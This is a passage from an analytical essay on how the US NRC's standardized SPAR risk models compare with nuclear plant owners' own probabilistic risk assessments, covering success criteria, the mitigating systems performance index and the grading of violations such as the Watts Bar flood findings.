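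Suppose the laboratory builds a SPAR model of the imaginary plant, using a national average of 0.03 grid failures a year and industry data for the diesels. It then asks the owner how long the batteries last. The owner will say four hours if it employs Team A and eight if it employs Team B. The eight-hour figure assumes that operators switch off the unneeded loads, so the laboratory uses the first SPAR-H estimate of 0.044 for the chance that they fail to do so.

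| Input to the SPAR model | Owner employs Team A | Owner employs Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of offsite power, per year | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Both diesels fail | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Nobody restores power in time | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| Core damage from this sequence, per year | 1.05E-5 | 3.5E-6 |

The plant is the same in both columns, but the regulator's estimate differs by a factor of three depending on which team it asked. Comparing the SPAR model with Team B's would not reveal the problem. Team B's estimate, after the corrections described earlier, was 1.6E-6. The NRC would notice that its SPAR model gave about twice that, and would trace most of the gap to the grid data. The comparison would not flag the battery life, because both models assume eight hours.

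The success criteria raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Buell told the committee that the modellers relied heavily on NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants. Six years later, the staff and the laboratory wrote in the NRC's *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* that the criteria were "largely based" on those in the licensees' PRAs. *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC’s PRA Models*, a later account by Dennis and Campbell of the NRC staff, says the same. The two explanations may be compatible, since the event trees resembled those in NUREG-1150 and the modellers added plant-specific detail over the years. But if a licensee has wrongly concluded that one pump is enough, the NRC's model may well contain the same mistake.

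Licensees do not have to tell the NRC when they update their PRAs. Cheok said the staff were struggling with this. They often learned of a change only when they analysed an event at the plant and the licensee told them that the model was out of date. Mario Bonaca, another committee member, thought there should be a better way to get updates. In 2015 the staff were still comparing results only where a licensee had volunteered them.

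The newer parts of the models rely on licensees even more. To add fires to its model of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the laboratory took fire sequences from the licensee's own fire PRA, which contained thousands, and combined similar ones. Cheok said that the NRC would find it harder to model shutdown accidents if the licensee had no model of them. The failure data depend less on any single licensee, but much of the raw information comes from a database run by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

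The NRC has also worked with the Electric Power Research Institute on issues that caused important differences between SPAR models and licensees' PRAs. Together they developed a method for estimating how often support system failures start accidents, and the laboratory put it into every SPAR model. The method was useful because the standard gave little guidance on such failures. But if licensees adopt it too, agreement between their PRAs and the SPAR models will be weaker evidence that the estimates are right.

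### Calculating success criteria independently

The most direct way for a regulator to stop relying on licensees' success criteria is to calculate its own. Esmaili, Helton and colleagues (2011) did this for Surry, a PWR in Virginia, and Peach Bottom, a BWR in Pennsylvania. They used MELCOR, a computer code that simulates how a reactor heats up, loses water and eventually melts. They chose these plants because the NRC already had well-tested MELCOR models from another project.

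The team first had to choose among competing definitions of core damage. In a severe accident, the metal cladding around the fuel reacts with steam, and above about 1,580°C the reaction becomes much more energetic. The team simulated a range of accidents and compared how long before this point several possible warning signs appeared, including water levels and temperatures. They chose a peak cladding temperature of 1,204°C (2,200°F) because the core always reached it before the rapid reaction began, the margin was not excessive, and the definition worked for both types of reactor.

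The team then ran accident sequences with different combinations of working equipment, often assuming that operators did very little, to find the minimum equipment that kept the core below that temperature. One question, which the 2004 task group had also raised, was how many relief valves operators must open to cool a PWR by injecting water. Licensees of about half of the American PWRs claimed that one valve was enough, and the others said two. The SPAR models required two for every PWR. In 2005 Buell thought that the existing calculations tended to support two.

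One valve was enough for Surry's type of plant, so the NRC changed the requirement in the SPAR models of six PWRs with similar designs. It also reduced the equipment those models required immediately after a large pipe break. For BWRs with the two older types of containment, it gave more credit to the small pumps that normally supply the control rod drives. All these changes lower the estimated risk or leave it unchanged, so the regulator's standard assumptions had been too pessimistic in these cases.

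Esmaili and colleagues did not make every change that their results supported. Some of the blackout calculations suggested that the core would survive longer than the SPAR models assumed, but the models already assumed core damage once the batteries ran out, so a better calculation of how fast the core heats up would make little difference. The team also checked its work against the PRA standard and acknowledged that it had not formally documented the sources of model uncertainty.

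The work has since spread slowly to other designs. The NRC analysed Byron, a PWR in Illinois, to check the criteria for a group of similar plants with four cooling loops, then extended the calculations to Duane Arnold, a BWR in Iowa. Dennis and Campbell describe further work on BWRs of that type, covering the portable emergency equipment that plants can use when they lose power and whether pumps can keep injecting water after the containment has failed. Each study makes the criteria for one group of plants less dependent on licensees' calculations. None of them shows how long a particular plant's batteries last, which requires examining the batteries, the loads connected to them and the operators' drills.

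### Reviewing the regulator's models

In 2006 the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, recommended a formal process for keeping its PRA models representative of the real plants. The staff issued a quality assurance plan the same year. The revised plan, *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013), tells modellers to record significant differences between a SPAR model and the plant's design. If a success criterion differs greatly from the licensee's, they should calculate how much the difference matters. Analysts report errors through a shared database, and the laboratory tracks the important ones until they are resolved.

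The NRC staff's general goal in the plan is Capability Category I, though they accept that a standardized model cannot meet all of its requirements. Category I is a grade below what the NRC expects of licensees for most decisions. The staff say this is because they use the SPAR models mainly to sort events and faults by importance, whereas a licensee uses its PRA to justify changes to the plant. The lower goal is reasonable as long as the NRC treats a SPAR result as a reason to ask questions, but it is harder to defend when the NRC counts the result against a licensee with a more detailed model.

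The NRC also had two SPAR models peer reviewed, one for a BWR and one for a PWR, in 2009 or 2010 (its documents give both dates). Reactor owners' groups helped carry out the reviews, using the same standard that applies to licensees. The reviewers praised the models' structure and found their level of detail appropriate. They judged the models a suitable tool "to provide a check on the utility PRA and to prompt questions", given the laboratory's limited access to data and resources.

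The reviewers also suggested improvements, including better treatment of grid failures and of support-system failures that start accidents. The staff completed the high-priority ones by August 2015. Because all the models share the same structure, reviewing two of them could expose weaknesses common to the whole set, but it could not show whether the laboratory had connected the right pump to the right power supply in its models of the other plants.

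### Other ways for a regulator to build a model

The NRC has also studied one site in much greater depth. Its Level 3 project follows accidents from the initiating event through core damage and the release of radioactivity to the effects on people and the environment, whereas the SPAR models mostly stop at core damage. The project covers the site's two PWRs and the spent fuel in its pools and casks.

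The NRC intended to use existing methods but had to develop new ones in several areas, including accidents that affect more than one reactor and the risk from spent fuel. The project has also taken a long time. The commissioners asked for it in response to a 2011 staff paper, and *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025), the draft overview of accidents at low power and during shutdown, appeared in September 2025. In the 2015 status report, the staff said the project was one reason they had slowed work on adding fires and earthquakes to the SPAR models.

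A study like this can reveal risks that a standard model leaves out, but a regulator could not afford one for every plant. The regulator also still depends on licensees. For this study, the NRC relied on information that the plant's owner provided voluntarily.

Other countries' regulators have built models too. Spain's Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear has followed the American approach with a set called SPAR-CSN. Spain has only a handful of reactors, so its regulator gains less from being able to run models of the whole fleet at once. In France, the state's nuclear safety institute published its own PRA of the country's 900-megawatt reactors in 1990, while the operator, EDF, published one for the larger 1,300-megawatt series. EDF had built its reactors in long runs of nearly identical units, so a single detailed model could represent dozens of them. The American fleet has too many different designs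 for that, so the NRC had to standardize its models instead.

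## Comparing two models of the same plant

Once the NRC had a model of every plant, it could compare each model with the licensee's PRA and look for the reasons for any differences. It did this across the whole fleet in 2005, while preparing the mitigating systems performance index (MSPI), the rating of safety systems for which the 2004 task group had chosen 41 supporting requirements. The index relies on importance figures from the licensee's own PRA, so the NRC needed some assurance that those figures were sound.

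The NRC originally asked every licensee to check its PRA against the 41 requirements and to resolve its serious peer review findings (grade A or B), or show that the open ones could not affect the index. Don Dube of the NRC told the agency's advisory committee in November 2005, at the meeting where Idaho National Laboratory described its models, that an industry survey had found many licensees could not do both in time. The industry proposed, he said, that reactor owners' groups compare their members' PRAs with one another instead of having each licensee check its PRA against the requirements. The NRC accepted, but added a comparison with its own SPAR models.

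Apostolakis, the chairman, objected that the substitute defeated the purpose of the second task. Many of the PRAs were older than the ASME standard. He asked whether the licensees would just ignore a plant that had included something four similar plants had left out. Comparing PRAs shows where one differs from the others, but checking each against a list can also show what they have all omitted.

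### Birnbaum importance

The comparison used Birnbaum importance, the change in CDF per unit change in a component's failure probability. Analysts can calculate it from numbers that any PRA produces:

Birnbaum importance = CDF × component's share of CDF / component's failure probability

The share is the fraction of the CDF that comes from cut sets containing the component's failure. Analysts get the same answer if they calculate the CDF with the component certain to fail and subtract the CDF with the component certain to work. The result therefore depends on how often the plant needs the component and how likely everything else is to cope without it, not on the component's own failure probability.

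The two imaginary teams show why this reveals more than total CDF. The table covers one of the two diesel generators. It uses the teams' estimates after the corrections for the PRA standard, again with all other accidents at 2E-5 a year.

| | Team A | Team B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total CDF, per year | 2.7E-5 | 2.2E-5 | 1.25 |
| Share of CDF from this diesel's independent failure | 18.5% | 5.2% | 3.6 |
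| This diesel's failure probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Birnbaum importance, per year | 1.0E-4 | 2.2E-5 | 4.5 |

Nobody would investigate a difference of 25% in total CDF. But the teams disagree by a factor of 4.5 about how much the diesel matters, and the index multiplies that figure by the plant's recent performance:

index = sum over components of Birnbaum importance × (recent failure probability − industry baseline) + a similar sum for time out of service

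Suppose recent failures raise the estimate for this diesel from a baseline of 0.05 to 0.07. The index rises by 2E-6 with Team A's PRA and by 4.4E-7 with Team B's. The NRC rates a system green up to 1E-6, white above that and yellow above 1E-5. The same failures would therefore turn the system white under Team A's PRA but leave it green under Team B's.

### The trial at 20 reactors

The NRC had already seen this problem in a trial of the index at 20 reactors, which collected data from September 2002 to February 2003. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (NUREG-1816), published in February 2005, compares the licensees' PRAs with the 11 SPAR models that covered those reactors. Most of the total CDFs agreed within a factor of two or three, but the importance of individual components often differed much more.

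At Braidwood in Illinois, for example, a diesel-driven pump supplies backup water to the steam generators. Its share of CDF, divided by its failure probability, was eight times higher in the SPAR model than in the licensee's PRA. The staff and their contractors went through the cut sets of both models to find the causes of such differences. They usually changed the SPAR model, but sometimes the licensee changed its PRA. Afterwards, the two figures for the Braidwood pump were within 3% of each other. Across all the plants, the models agreed to within a factor of two on average.

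That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff had put some of the licensees' own success criteria, initiating event frequencies and failure probabilities into the SPAR models, against the normal rules for building them. But the adjusted models were still useful, because the staff then switched the borrowed assumptions back, one group at a time, to see which ones mattered.

At Braidwood, the models differed on how many relief valves operators must open to cool the core when the steam generators are unavailable. The licensee assumed that one valve was enough, while the standard SPAR rule required two. This was the only group of assumptions tested for Braidwood that changed a rating. With the original SPAR model, the backup heat removal system at Unit 1 would have been rated yellow instead of white, and the one at Unit 2 white instead of green.

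Across all 11 models, the NRC found only three issues that could have a large effect on the index. The large effects came from success criteria and initiating event frequencies. Differences of a factor of two or three in equipment failure probabilities mattered much less.

The trial produced 100 ratings for the last quarter of 2002. Three were white with the licensees' PRAs and two with the adjusted SPAR models. The backup heat removal system at Palo Verde 2 in Arizona was white only with the licensee's PRA, which gave a score of 3.0E-6, compared with 7.3E-7 from the regulator's model. The staff also proposed a cap on the effect of the single worst failure, so that one chance failure could not turn a system white. With the cap, both sets of models gave only one white rating, for Braidwood 1.

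Some of the errors in the trial were in the failure counts, not the risk models. One plant appeared to have counted the same failure 12 times by reporting it in every quarter for three years. At Salem 1 in New Jersey, the staff reduced the count of start failures for service water pumps from 17 to zero.

### From 103 reactors to 260 outliers

The staff could not rework every plant's SPAR model in the same way. They had about three months to enter the licensees' figures, compare them with the SPAR models and identify the outliers. Dube said there were about 3,000 components in some parts of his talk and 5,000 in others. Most were pumps and diesel generators, and many had two Birnbaum figures, one for failing to start and one for failing to run.

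*Mitigating Systems Performance Index Plant Comparison Database* (Mrowca and Dube, 2005) reports that by July 2005 the staff had figures representing all 103 operating reactors. They had matched 1,574 records, or about 85%, with the same components in the SPAR models. About 300 had no match because the SPAR model left the component out or had discarded its cut sets as too small, so the comparison could not test the licensee's figures for them at that stage.

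The staff sorted the components into about 30 groups of similar equipment at similar plants. They grouped diesel generators by how much emergency power the plant had, counting a generator shared between two reactors as half. Within each group, they looked for components whose figure in the licensee's PRA was far from both the group's normal range and the SPAR figure.

The SPAR models are standardized, so most of the variation among them should come from plant design. This helped the staff interpret unusual figures. If a plant's SPAR model and the licensee's PRA both give a component an unusually low importance for its group, the plant probably has some feature that makes the component less necessary. If only the PRA does, its data or modelling is the more likely cause.

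This left about 260 outliers. For each one, Dube, two NRC colleagues, contractors and some of the agency's regional analysts asked whether a difference in design explained the figure, and if not, whether a difference in operation did, such as a procedure for borrowing power from a neighbouring reactor. If neither did, they looked for a difference in modelling.

### A diesel generator with two values

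One outlier was a diesel generator at a plant in the group with about three generators. Its Birnbaum importance was around 1E-6 in the licensee's PRA and 30 times higher, 3E-5, in the NRC's SPAR model. If the generator's failure probability rose by 0.05, the index would rise by 5E-8 using the licensee's value and by 1.5E-6 using the NRC's. The larger increase would be enough to turn the system white.

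A low figure can be correct. Dube mentioned plants that had installed a separate way to cool the seals of the reactor's main pumps during a blackout. Losing a diesel generator is less dangerous at such a plant, and the SPAR model might wrongly omit the feature. But the figure might also be low because the licensee assumed that the grid hardly ever fails. The size of the gap between the two models' results doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone had to read the cut sets.

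Across this group, the licensees' figures and the SPAR figures had almost the same distribution. Dube took this as a sign that most teams modelled blackouts in much the same way. Thomas Kress, a committee member, replied that the causes of variation could be cancelling out by coincidence, and Dube accepted that this was possible. The outlier supports Kress's caution, because the two distributions looked nearly identical even though the two figures for that plant differed by a factor of 30.

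### Losing service water once in a million years

A plant's service water system draws water from a river, lake or sea to cool equipment. Operating experience suggested that a plant would lose service water about 4E-4 times a year. Some licensees' estimates were ten or a hundred times lower, and a few were below 1E-6.

In a fleet of 100 reactors, a frequency of 4E-4 means one loss of service water every 25 years, while 1E-6 means one every 10,000 years. Dube thought a good site might justify an estimate 10 or even 30 times below the average, but not one nearly a thousand times below it.

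Robert Buell of Idaho National Laboratory offered an explanation for estimates like these. Many licensees calculated the frequency with a fault tree of pumps and valves, and several pumps rarely fail together by chance. The trees usually left out problems with the water itself, such as storm debris, silt, grass and shoals of fish, which can block the intake for every pump at once. Buell said such problems had caused more than 30 plant shutdowns, including a couple of service water failures.

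An estimate that is too low also distorts the calculated importance of other equipment. If a plant has a backup pump for use when service water fails, the pump's Birnbaum importance is roughly proportional to the frequency of that failure. If the model's frequency were 400 times too low, the pump would appear to make almost no difference to risk.

### Pumps for which the SPAR models were wrong

At many pressurized water reactors, once the plant has used up its tank of emergency water after a small leak, low-pressure pumps collect water from the bottom of the containment building and feed it to the high-pressure pumps, which send it back to the core. The SPAR figures for these low-pressure pumps were systematically lower than the licensees'.

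Dube doubted that the owners of so many plants had all made the same mistake. A shared error was more likely in the SPAR models, which took their data from a single list. The SPAR models used a small-leak frequency of 4E-4 a year, while most licensees used 2E-3 to 3E-3. The figures probably differed because many licensees counted stuck-open relief valves and failed pump seals as small leaks, whereas the SPAR figure covered mainly broken pipes.

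Changing the SPAR figure to match would not have been right for every purpose. The NRC was also worried that a leak could tear insulation off pipes and clog the strainers through which these pumps draw their water. A broken pipe can cause this, but Dube pointed out that a relief valve discharging into a tank might not, so an analyst studying clogged strainers could overstate the risk by using the higher frequency.

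The low leak frequency also concealed a disagreement. Michael Cheok, Dube's colleague, described a plant whose pump had almost the same Birnbaum importance in both models. Anyone who compared only those two numbers would have moved on. An invented example shows what may have happened:

| | SPAR model | Licensee's PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Small leaks, per year | 4E-4 | 2.5E-3 |
| Chance that a leak causes core damage if this pump fails | 0.025 | 0.004 |
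| Birnbaum importance, per year | 1E-5 | 1E-5 |

If the laboratory corrected only the leak frequency, the SPAR figure would rise to 6.3E-5, about six times the licensee's. The models agree only because the SPAR model uses a lower leak frequency and the licensee's model uses a higher probability that the plant survives a leak.

The staff noticed the real case because they had looked at the whole group. The licensee's figure was in the middle of the licensees' range, but the SPAR figure was near the top of the SPAR range. Mrowca and Dube had planned to rank components in a similar way, dividing each set of figures into quarters and looking for components in very different quarters of the two sets. The ranking still works if an error multiplies every SPAR figure in a group by the same amount, because their order doesn't change. The ranking would not reveal an error that all the licensees shared.

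### The causes

Dube gave the committee a list of the problems that his team attributed to the licensees' PRAs, with counts for the most common:

| Problem in the licensee's PRA | Cases |
|---|---|
| Open A or B findings that might affect the index | 16 |
| Cut-off too high, or results that had not settled | 14 |
| Frequency of losing offsite power too low | 9 |
| No fault tree for support-system failures that start accidents | 5 |

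Peer reviewers had already recorded the open findings, so these were not really a result of the comparison. The cut-off problems are more interesting because Birnbaum importance is more sensitive than CDF to the loss of small cut sets. In the Individual Plant Examinations, reviewers had thought it unlikely that discarding these cut sets made much difference to CDF. Suppose a valve with a failure probability of 0.001 appears in 50 cut sets of 5E-10 a year each. Together they add a negligible 2.5E-8 to the CDF. The valve's Birnbaum importance is 2.5E-8 / 0.001, or 2.5E-5, slightly more than Team B's figure for a diesel generator. A cut-off of 1E-9 discards all 50 cut sets, and the valve's importance falls to zero. Some licensees used that cut-off or 1E-10, in some cases because their models were too complex for the software to go lower. The SPAR models used 1E-12.

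The low estimates of how often a plant would lose offsite power were typically a third to a fifth of what the staff expected. One plant with a low estimate was in the middle of the area hit by the 2003 northeastern blackout, yet its licensee's figure was about ten times too low.

Other problems included optimistic assumptions about restoring power after the batteries had run out, and about pumping water into a boiling water reactor after its containment had failed. One PRA did not account for the time a diesel generator spends in maintenance. The team found fewer than one problem per plant on average, though some plants had three, and Dube thought this result was not bad.

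The team also found faults in the SPAR models. The models overestimated the frequency of losing an emergency electrical bus by about a factor of ten, apparently because they used a rate for circuit breakers that open by mistake. Some modelled the loss of one direct-current bus but not its twin, which made identical pumps look unequal. The models also used the same frequency for loss of service water at every plant, even though some sites had good reasons for a different value. In a couple of cases, operators had an approved procedure for running a steam-driven pump by hand and practised it regularly, but the SPAR model gave them little credit.

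Dube was less sure than Buell that the SPAR rule of two relief valves was right. He had managed detailed calculations for two plants and thought the answer depended on the size of the valves, the reactor's power and the pressure its pumps could reach. When the staff asked for evidence, Duke Power sent a 1,000-page calculation showing that two valves were enough, and in some circumstances one.

The comparison was still under way when Dube spoke. The staff were asking licensees to justify figures that the staff could not explain, and were reporting faults in the SPAR models to the people who maintained those models.

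### Reviewing the cut sets

Idaho National Laboratory was also doing a slower comparison of the models, one plant at a time. Licensees typically supplied 10,000 to 40,000 cut sets. Buell and his colleagues loaded them into the same software as the SPAR model and matched about 150 of the most important basic events in the two models. They then compared the Birnbaum importance of the two events in each pair.

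The reviewers first corrected errors in the SPAR model's logic. They then temporarily replaced its data with the licensee's, so that any remaining differences came from the structure of the models. They stopped when the total CDFs were within a factor of two, the chance of core damage after each initiating event was between half and three times the licensee's figure, and a score for the scatter in Birnbaum importance had fallen to 0.2. Buell said they had chosen these limits based on how much time the work took, so the limits are not a standard of accuracy.

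At St. Lucie in Florida, the scatter score started at 1.9 and fell sharply, but four components, all diesel generators or direct-current buses, remained outliers. The licensee expected grid power to return sooner than the NRC did, which made the diesels less important in its PRA. The licensee also assumed that one relief valve was enough to cool the core, while the NRC's SPAR model required two. Losing a direct-current bus disables one valve, so it mattered little in the licensee's PRA but ruled out that way of cooling the core in the SPAR model.

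The laboratory left both differences in place. Buell said they had almost no effect on the plant's total CDF but would matter a good deal if the NRC had to judge a fault in one of those components.

For the plants reviewed so far, when the SPAR models used the licensees' data, their CDFs averaged 1.1 times the licensees' own. This suggests the models had similar logic, at least after the corrections. With the laboratory's data, the SPAR results were usually lower than the licensees', because the laboratory's records were more recent and showed fewer failures.

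Apostolakis noticed that the laboratory's list of the ten main modelling disputes omitted human error. He recalled two nearly identical plants in the Individual Plant Examinations whose estimates for one operator action were 1E-6 and 1E-3. John Schroeder, Buell's colleague, explained that replacing the data also replaced the human error probabilities, which removed disagreements about them from that step. The disagreements returned when the laboratory restored its own figures, but it did not try to resolve them: "SPAR-H is our method and our numbers are our numbers." Apostolakis said that, in that case, the committee might as well cancel its December meeting on human error.

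He was right to object, because a list of important disputes that left out human error could have led the NRC's managers to think the subject no longer mattered. The laboratory did have good reason to set human error aside while it checked the logic. Buell said the highest-ranking human error issue would have been about 15th. It concerned operators starting decay heat removal at boiling water reactors. Licensees typically put the probability that operators would fail to do this at a tenth of the NRC's estimate.

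The plant visits also suggested why similar plants had different models. Schroeder had seen sister plants with virtually identical equipment. One licensee assumed that a single relief valve was enough, and the other assumed that two were needed. One of them already had an acceptable CDF and saw no reason to study the question, while the other paid for an expensive calculation. He saw the same pattern with diesels that start and then fail some hours later. Licensees with four diesels rarely took credit for the hours a diesel ran before failing, but those with two generally did.

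Each of these refinements may be correct. But if licensees refine their models mainly where the first risk estimate is uncomfortably high, their corrections will tend to lower it, because they are more likely to find errors that overstate the risk at these plants than errors that understate it.

### Settling the disputes that many plants shared

The laboratory drew up its list of ten disputes after visiting every plant and noting where licensees disagreed with the SPAR models or with each other. By November 2005 it had resolved about half of them. These six show how varied they were:

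| Issue | Disagreement | Position in November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor coolant pump seals | How much the seals leak after they lose cooling | NRC had accepted Westinghouse's model for Westinghouse plants |
| Common-cause failure | SPAR probabilities were higher than the industry's | Gone, after the laboratory updated its data |
| Time until the core is uncovered | SPAR models assumed half an hour if they had no better information | Closer to an hour, after a search of earlier studies |
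| Restoring power after the batteries run out | SPAR models gave no credit; some licensees assumed a 50% chance | Open |
| Injecting water after a boiling water reactor's containment fails | Earlier NRC studies gave either full credit or none | SPAR models moving towards more credit |
| Support-system failures that start accidents | One standard frequency or a fault tree for each plant | Laboratory planned to develop a method |

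The common-cause dispute ended because better data became available, whereas the dispute about seals ended when the NRC reviewed and accepted Westinghouse's model, one of several competing models. Ashok Thadani, of the advisory committee's staff, pointed out that tests of the seals at the relevant temperatures and pressures had lasted only 30 to 45 minutes. The decision gave analysts a common model, but they still had no measurements of what happens to the seals several hours into a blackout.

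A list of disagreements also leaves out anything missing from both models. Neither the SPAR models nor the licensees' PRAs covered operators who make matters worse by taking a wrong action, so the list did not include such errors. Schroeder said that the SPAR models brought together established methods and the laboratory would not have known how to model these errors. Apostolakis later told the staff that if the licensees missed something, "then you'll be happy to miss it also". Cheok replied that the staff had listed the omission among the models' assumptions and might have to work on it later.

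The dispute about support systems led to the joint work between the NRC and EPRI. About two-thirds of licensees used fault trees to calculate how often a system such as service water would fail and start an accident. The rest used a single figure for that frequency, as the SPAR models did. A single figure can give the right CDF, but the model leaves out how a worn-out pump makes the accident more likely, so it understates the pump's importance. In the 20-reactor trial, including this effect changed a component's share of CDF by less than 1% in some cases and by as much as a factor of ten in others.

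Building the fault trees was also difficult. One approach took the probability that the system would fail within 24 hours and scaled it up to a year. Another added separate events for a year of operation. Both had drawbacks when analysts calculated importance. Schroeder had also seen trees at many plants that predicted far fewer failures than the plants had experienced. He wanted a method that the industry would accept, but said the laboratory would go ahead regardless. The NRC and EPRI eventually developed one together.

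## Acting when the two models disagree about a safety violation

In 2005 the NRC left some differences between its SPAR model for St. Lucie and the licensee's PRA unresolved. It is less able to do so when inspectors find a safety violation, because it then has to decide how serious the violation was, usually within months. It makes that decision through the Significance Determination Process, part of the Reactor Oversight Process it introduced in 2000. The licensee often presents a lower risk estimate than the NRC's.

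### From a violation to a colour

Inspectors begin with a performance deficiency, meaning something the licensee did wrong, such as following a poor maintenance procedure. A quick screening settles the simplest cases. For the others, a senior reactor analyst (an NRC risk specialist) usually changes the plant's SPAR model to represent the fault and calculates the change in CDF:

change in CDF = (CDF with the fault − normal CDF) × fraction of a year the fault lasted

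The result determines the colour of the finding. The boundaries are a factor of ten apart:

| Colour | Increase in CDF, per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1E-6 | Very low |
| White | 1E-6 to 1E-5 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1E-5 to 1E-4 | Substantial |
| Red | Above 1E-4 | High |

A finding worse than green can bring extra inspections. The NRC first sends the licensee a preliminary colour. The licensee can then present its own analysis at a public conference or reply in writing. If it does neither, it loses the right to appeal. The NRC intends to issue the final colour within 90 days of the preliminary letter, using the best information it has by then, even if the two sides still disagree.

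Suppose one of the imaginary plant's two diesel generators fails a test because a mechanic left a bolt loose. The engine last passed a test 60 days earlier. If it could not have run at any time since then, the fault lasted 60 days. If the bolt worked loose gradually and nobody knows when the engine became unable to run, the NRC's analysts count half the interval, or 30 days. (They would also add the repair time, which this example ignores.) With one diesel out of action, the chance of having no diesel power rises from 0.0035 to 0.05. Suppose the NRC uses Team A's corrected figures for the grid and the batteries, and the owner uses Team B's:

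| Duration of the fault | NRC's estimate | Owner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7.6E-6 (white) | 1.7E-6 (white) |
| 60 days | 1.5E-5 (yellow) | 3.4E-6 (white) |

The two sides' risk estimates differ by a factor of 4.5 in both rows, but they lead to different colours only if the fault lasted 60 days.

More generally, the effect of a gap depends on its size and on where the lower estimate lies within its band:

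| Owner's estimate | NRC's is 2 times higher | 10 times higher | 40 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3E-7 (green) | 6E-7 (green) | 3E-6 (white) | 1.2E-5 (yellow) |
| 2E-6 (white) | 4E-6 (white) | 2E-5 (yellow) | 8E-5 (yellow) |
| 6E-6 (white) | 1.2E-5 (yellow) | 6E-5 (yellow) | 2.4E-4 (red) |

An estimate twice the owner's changes a white finding to yellow only if the owner's estimate is above 5E-6. If owners' estimates were spread evenly over the white band on a logarithmic scale, this would happen about 30% of the time. An estimate ten times the owner's always changes white to yellow, and one 40 times the owner's changes white to red if the owner's estimate is above 2.5E-6.

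### The Union of Concerned Scientists' tally

Lochbaum (2015), in *Atomic Speedometers*, compared the two sides' estimates for yellow and red findings since 2000. Lochbaum, who directed the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, presented the results as car speeds. With every owner's speedometer at 55 miles per hour, the NRC's radar gun showed anything from 110 to 42,853. Dividing by 55 gives the ratios:

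| Finding | NRC's estimate divided by the owner's |
|---|---|
| Oconee, standby shutdown facility | 2.0 |
| Indian Point 2, steam generator tube leak | 4.3 |
| Browns Ferry, heat removal valve (high) | 4.4 |
| Palo Verde, emptied emergency cooling pipes | 6.6 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, flooding | 6.9 |
| Fort Calhoun, trip contactor | 7.1 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, Unit 1 | 12.5 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped stator, Unit 2 | 15.6 |
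| Fort Calhoun, flooding | 38 |
| Monticello, flooding | 40 |
| Browns Ferry, heat removal valve (low) | 100 |
| Watts Bar, flooding | 779 |

The NRC's estimate is higher in all 12 rows, and the median ratio is about 10, which is the width of one colour band. Three of the four largest gaps concern flooding. Browns Ferry appears twice, with a high and a low figure for the same valve. Leaving out one of these rows moves the median to 7 or 12.5, depending on which one is dropped.

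The table probably exaggerates how far the NRC's estimates usually exceed the owners', because Lochbaum included only findings that the NRC finally rated yellow or red. If the NRC's estimates were too low as often as they were too high, many of the violations it underestimated would have ended up green or white, and the table would omit them. The remaining cases would then show the NRC above the owners more often than not, even if neither side had a general bias. The owners' figures may also be unrepresentative, since a licensee contesting a preliminary yellow rating has an incentive to look for assumptions that lower the result.

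The two ratios for the dropped stator match the NRC's final estimates, which its staff reached after considering the owner's arguments, so Lochbaum's description of the NRC's figures as SPAR model results is not quite right. Lochbaum's two accounts are also inconsistent. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2017) found that the owners' estimates averaged 12.7% of the NRC's across ten findings, and named Palo Verde as the closest match, with a ratio of two. In the 2015 table, Palo Verde has a ratio of 6.6 and Oconee is the closest match.

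Lochbaum concluded that nobody should use the models for decisions until they agreed more closely. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a dozen contested cases, most involving floods or unusual equipment failures. The NRC's letters on two of the cases show in more detail why the estimates differed.

### Watts Bar and the 27-hour flood plan

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) owns the Watts Bar nuclear plant on the Tennessee River and manages dams upstream. TVA's plan for an extreme flood was to shut down the reactor and connect emergency cooling that would still work with part of the plant under water. Workers would have 27 hours from the flood warning to do this, and some of the pipe sections they would have to install weighed more than 400 pounds.

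In *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2013), a preliminary letter and inspection report, the NRC proposed colours for three findings. In June, it gave its final decision in *Watts Bar Unit 1 Nuclear Plant* (2013).

| Finding | Preliminary colour | Final colour |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream dams could overflow and collapse | Yellow, largely by judgment | White |
| Workers could not prepare the plant in 27 hours | Yellow (1.4E-5) | Yellow |
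| A temporary flood wall would have leaked | White (6.35E-6) | Green |

The first finding concerned TVA's error in calculating how much water the spillways at Fort Loudoun Dam would release. In 2009 TVA learned that they would release less than it had assumed, so an extreme flood could run over the dam's earth banks and destroy them. If the dam failed, the water would submerge the plant's diesel generators. TVA raised the banks with wire baskets full of gravel. For the period before that, the NRC treated core damage as certain if the dam failed, so its estimate depended almost entirely on how often a storm severe enough to destroy the dam would occur. The staff said they lacked the data and PRA tools to calculate that frequency accurately in time, and relied partly on judgment.

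TVA pointed out that the frequency of extreme rain at one spot is a poor guide to the frequency of equally heavy rain over a whole river basin. The NRC accepted this and corrected for the size of the area. It also added storms it had previously left out, which were less severe but could still overflow the dams. Together, these changes lowered the estimate tenfold, and the finding became white.

The dispute over the 27-hour plan was mainly about whether workers could finish the preparations in time. TVA's first timetable, based on simulated work at the plant, came to about 39 hours. Workers could not find some of the fire hose adapters, and one pipe section did not fit past the surrounding pipes. After replanning the work several times, TVA reduced the time to 25 hours and 57 minutes. TVA argued that even under the old plan, workers would have finished the two most important tasks, supplying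 water to the steam generators and to the reactor.

The NRC disagreed because the written procedure was an unprioritised list that did not put those tasks first. It allowed teams to work in parallel but had no instructions for doing so. TVA had also allowed no time for some earlier steps, including restoring offsite power, even though the storm that caused the flood might well have brought down the power lines. The staff halved their human error probabilities as a test and reported no significant difference. The test was useful because their estimate of 1.4E-5 was only 1.4 times the boundary between white and yellow.

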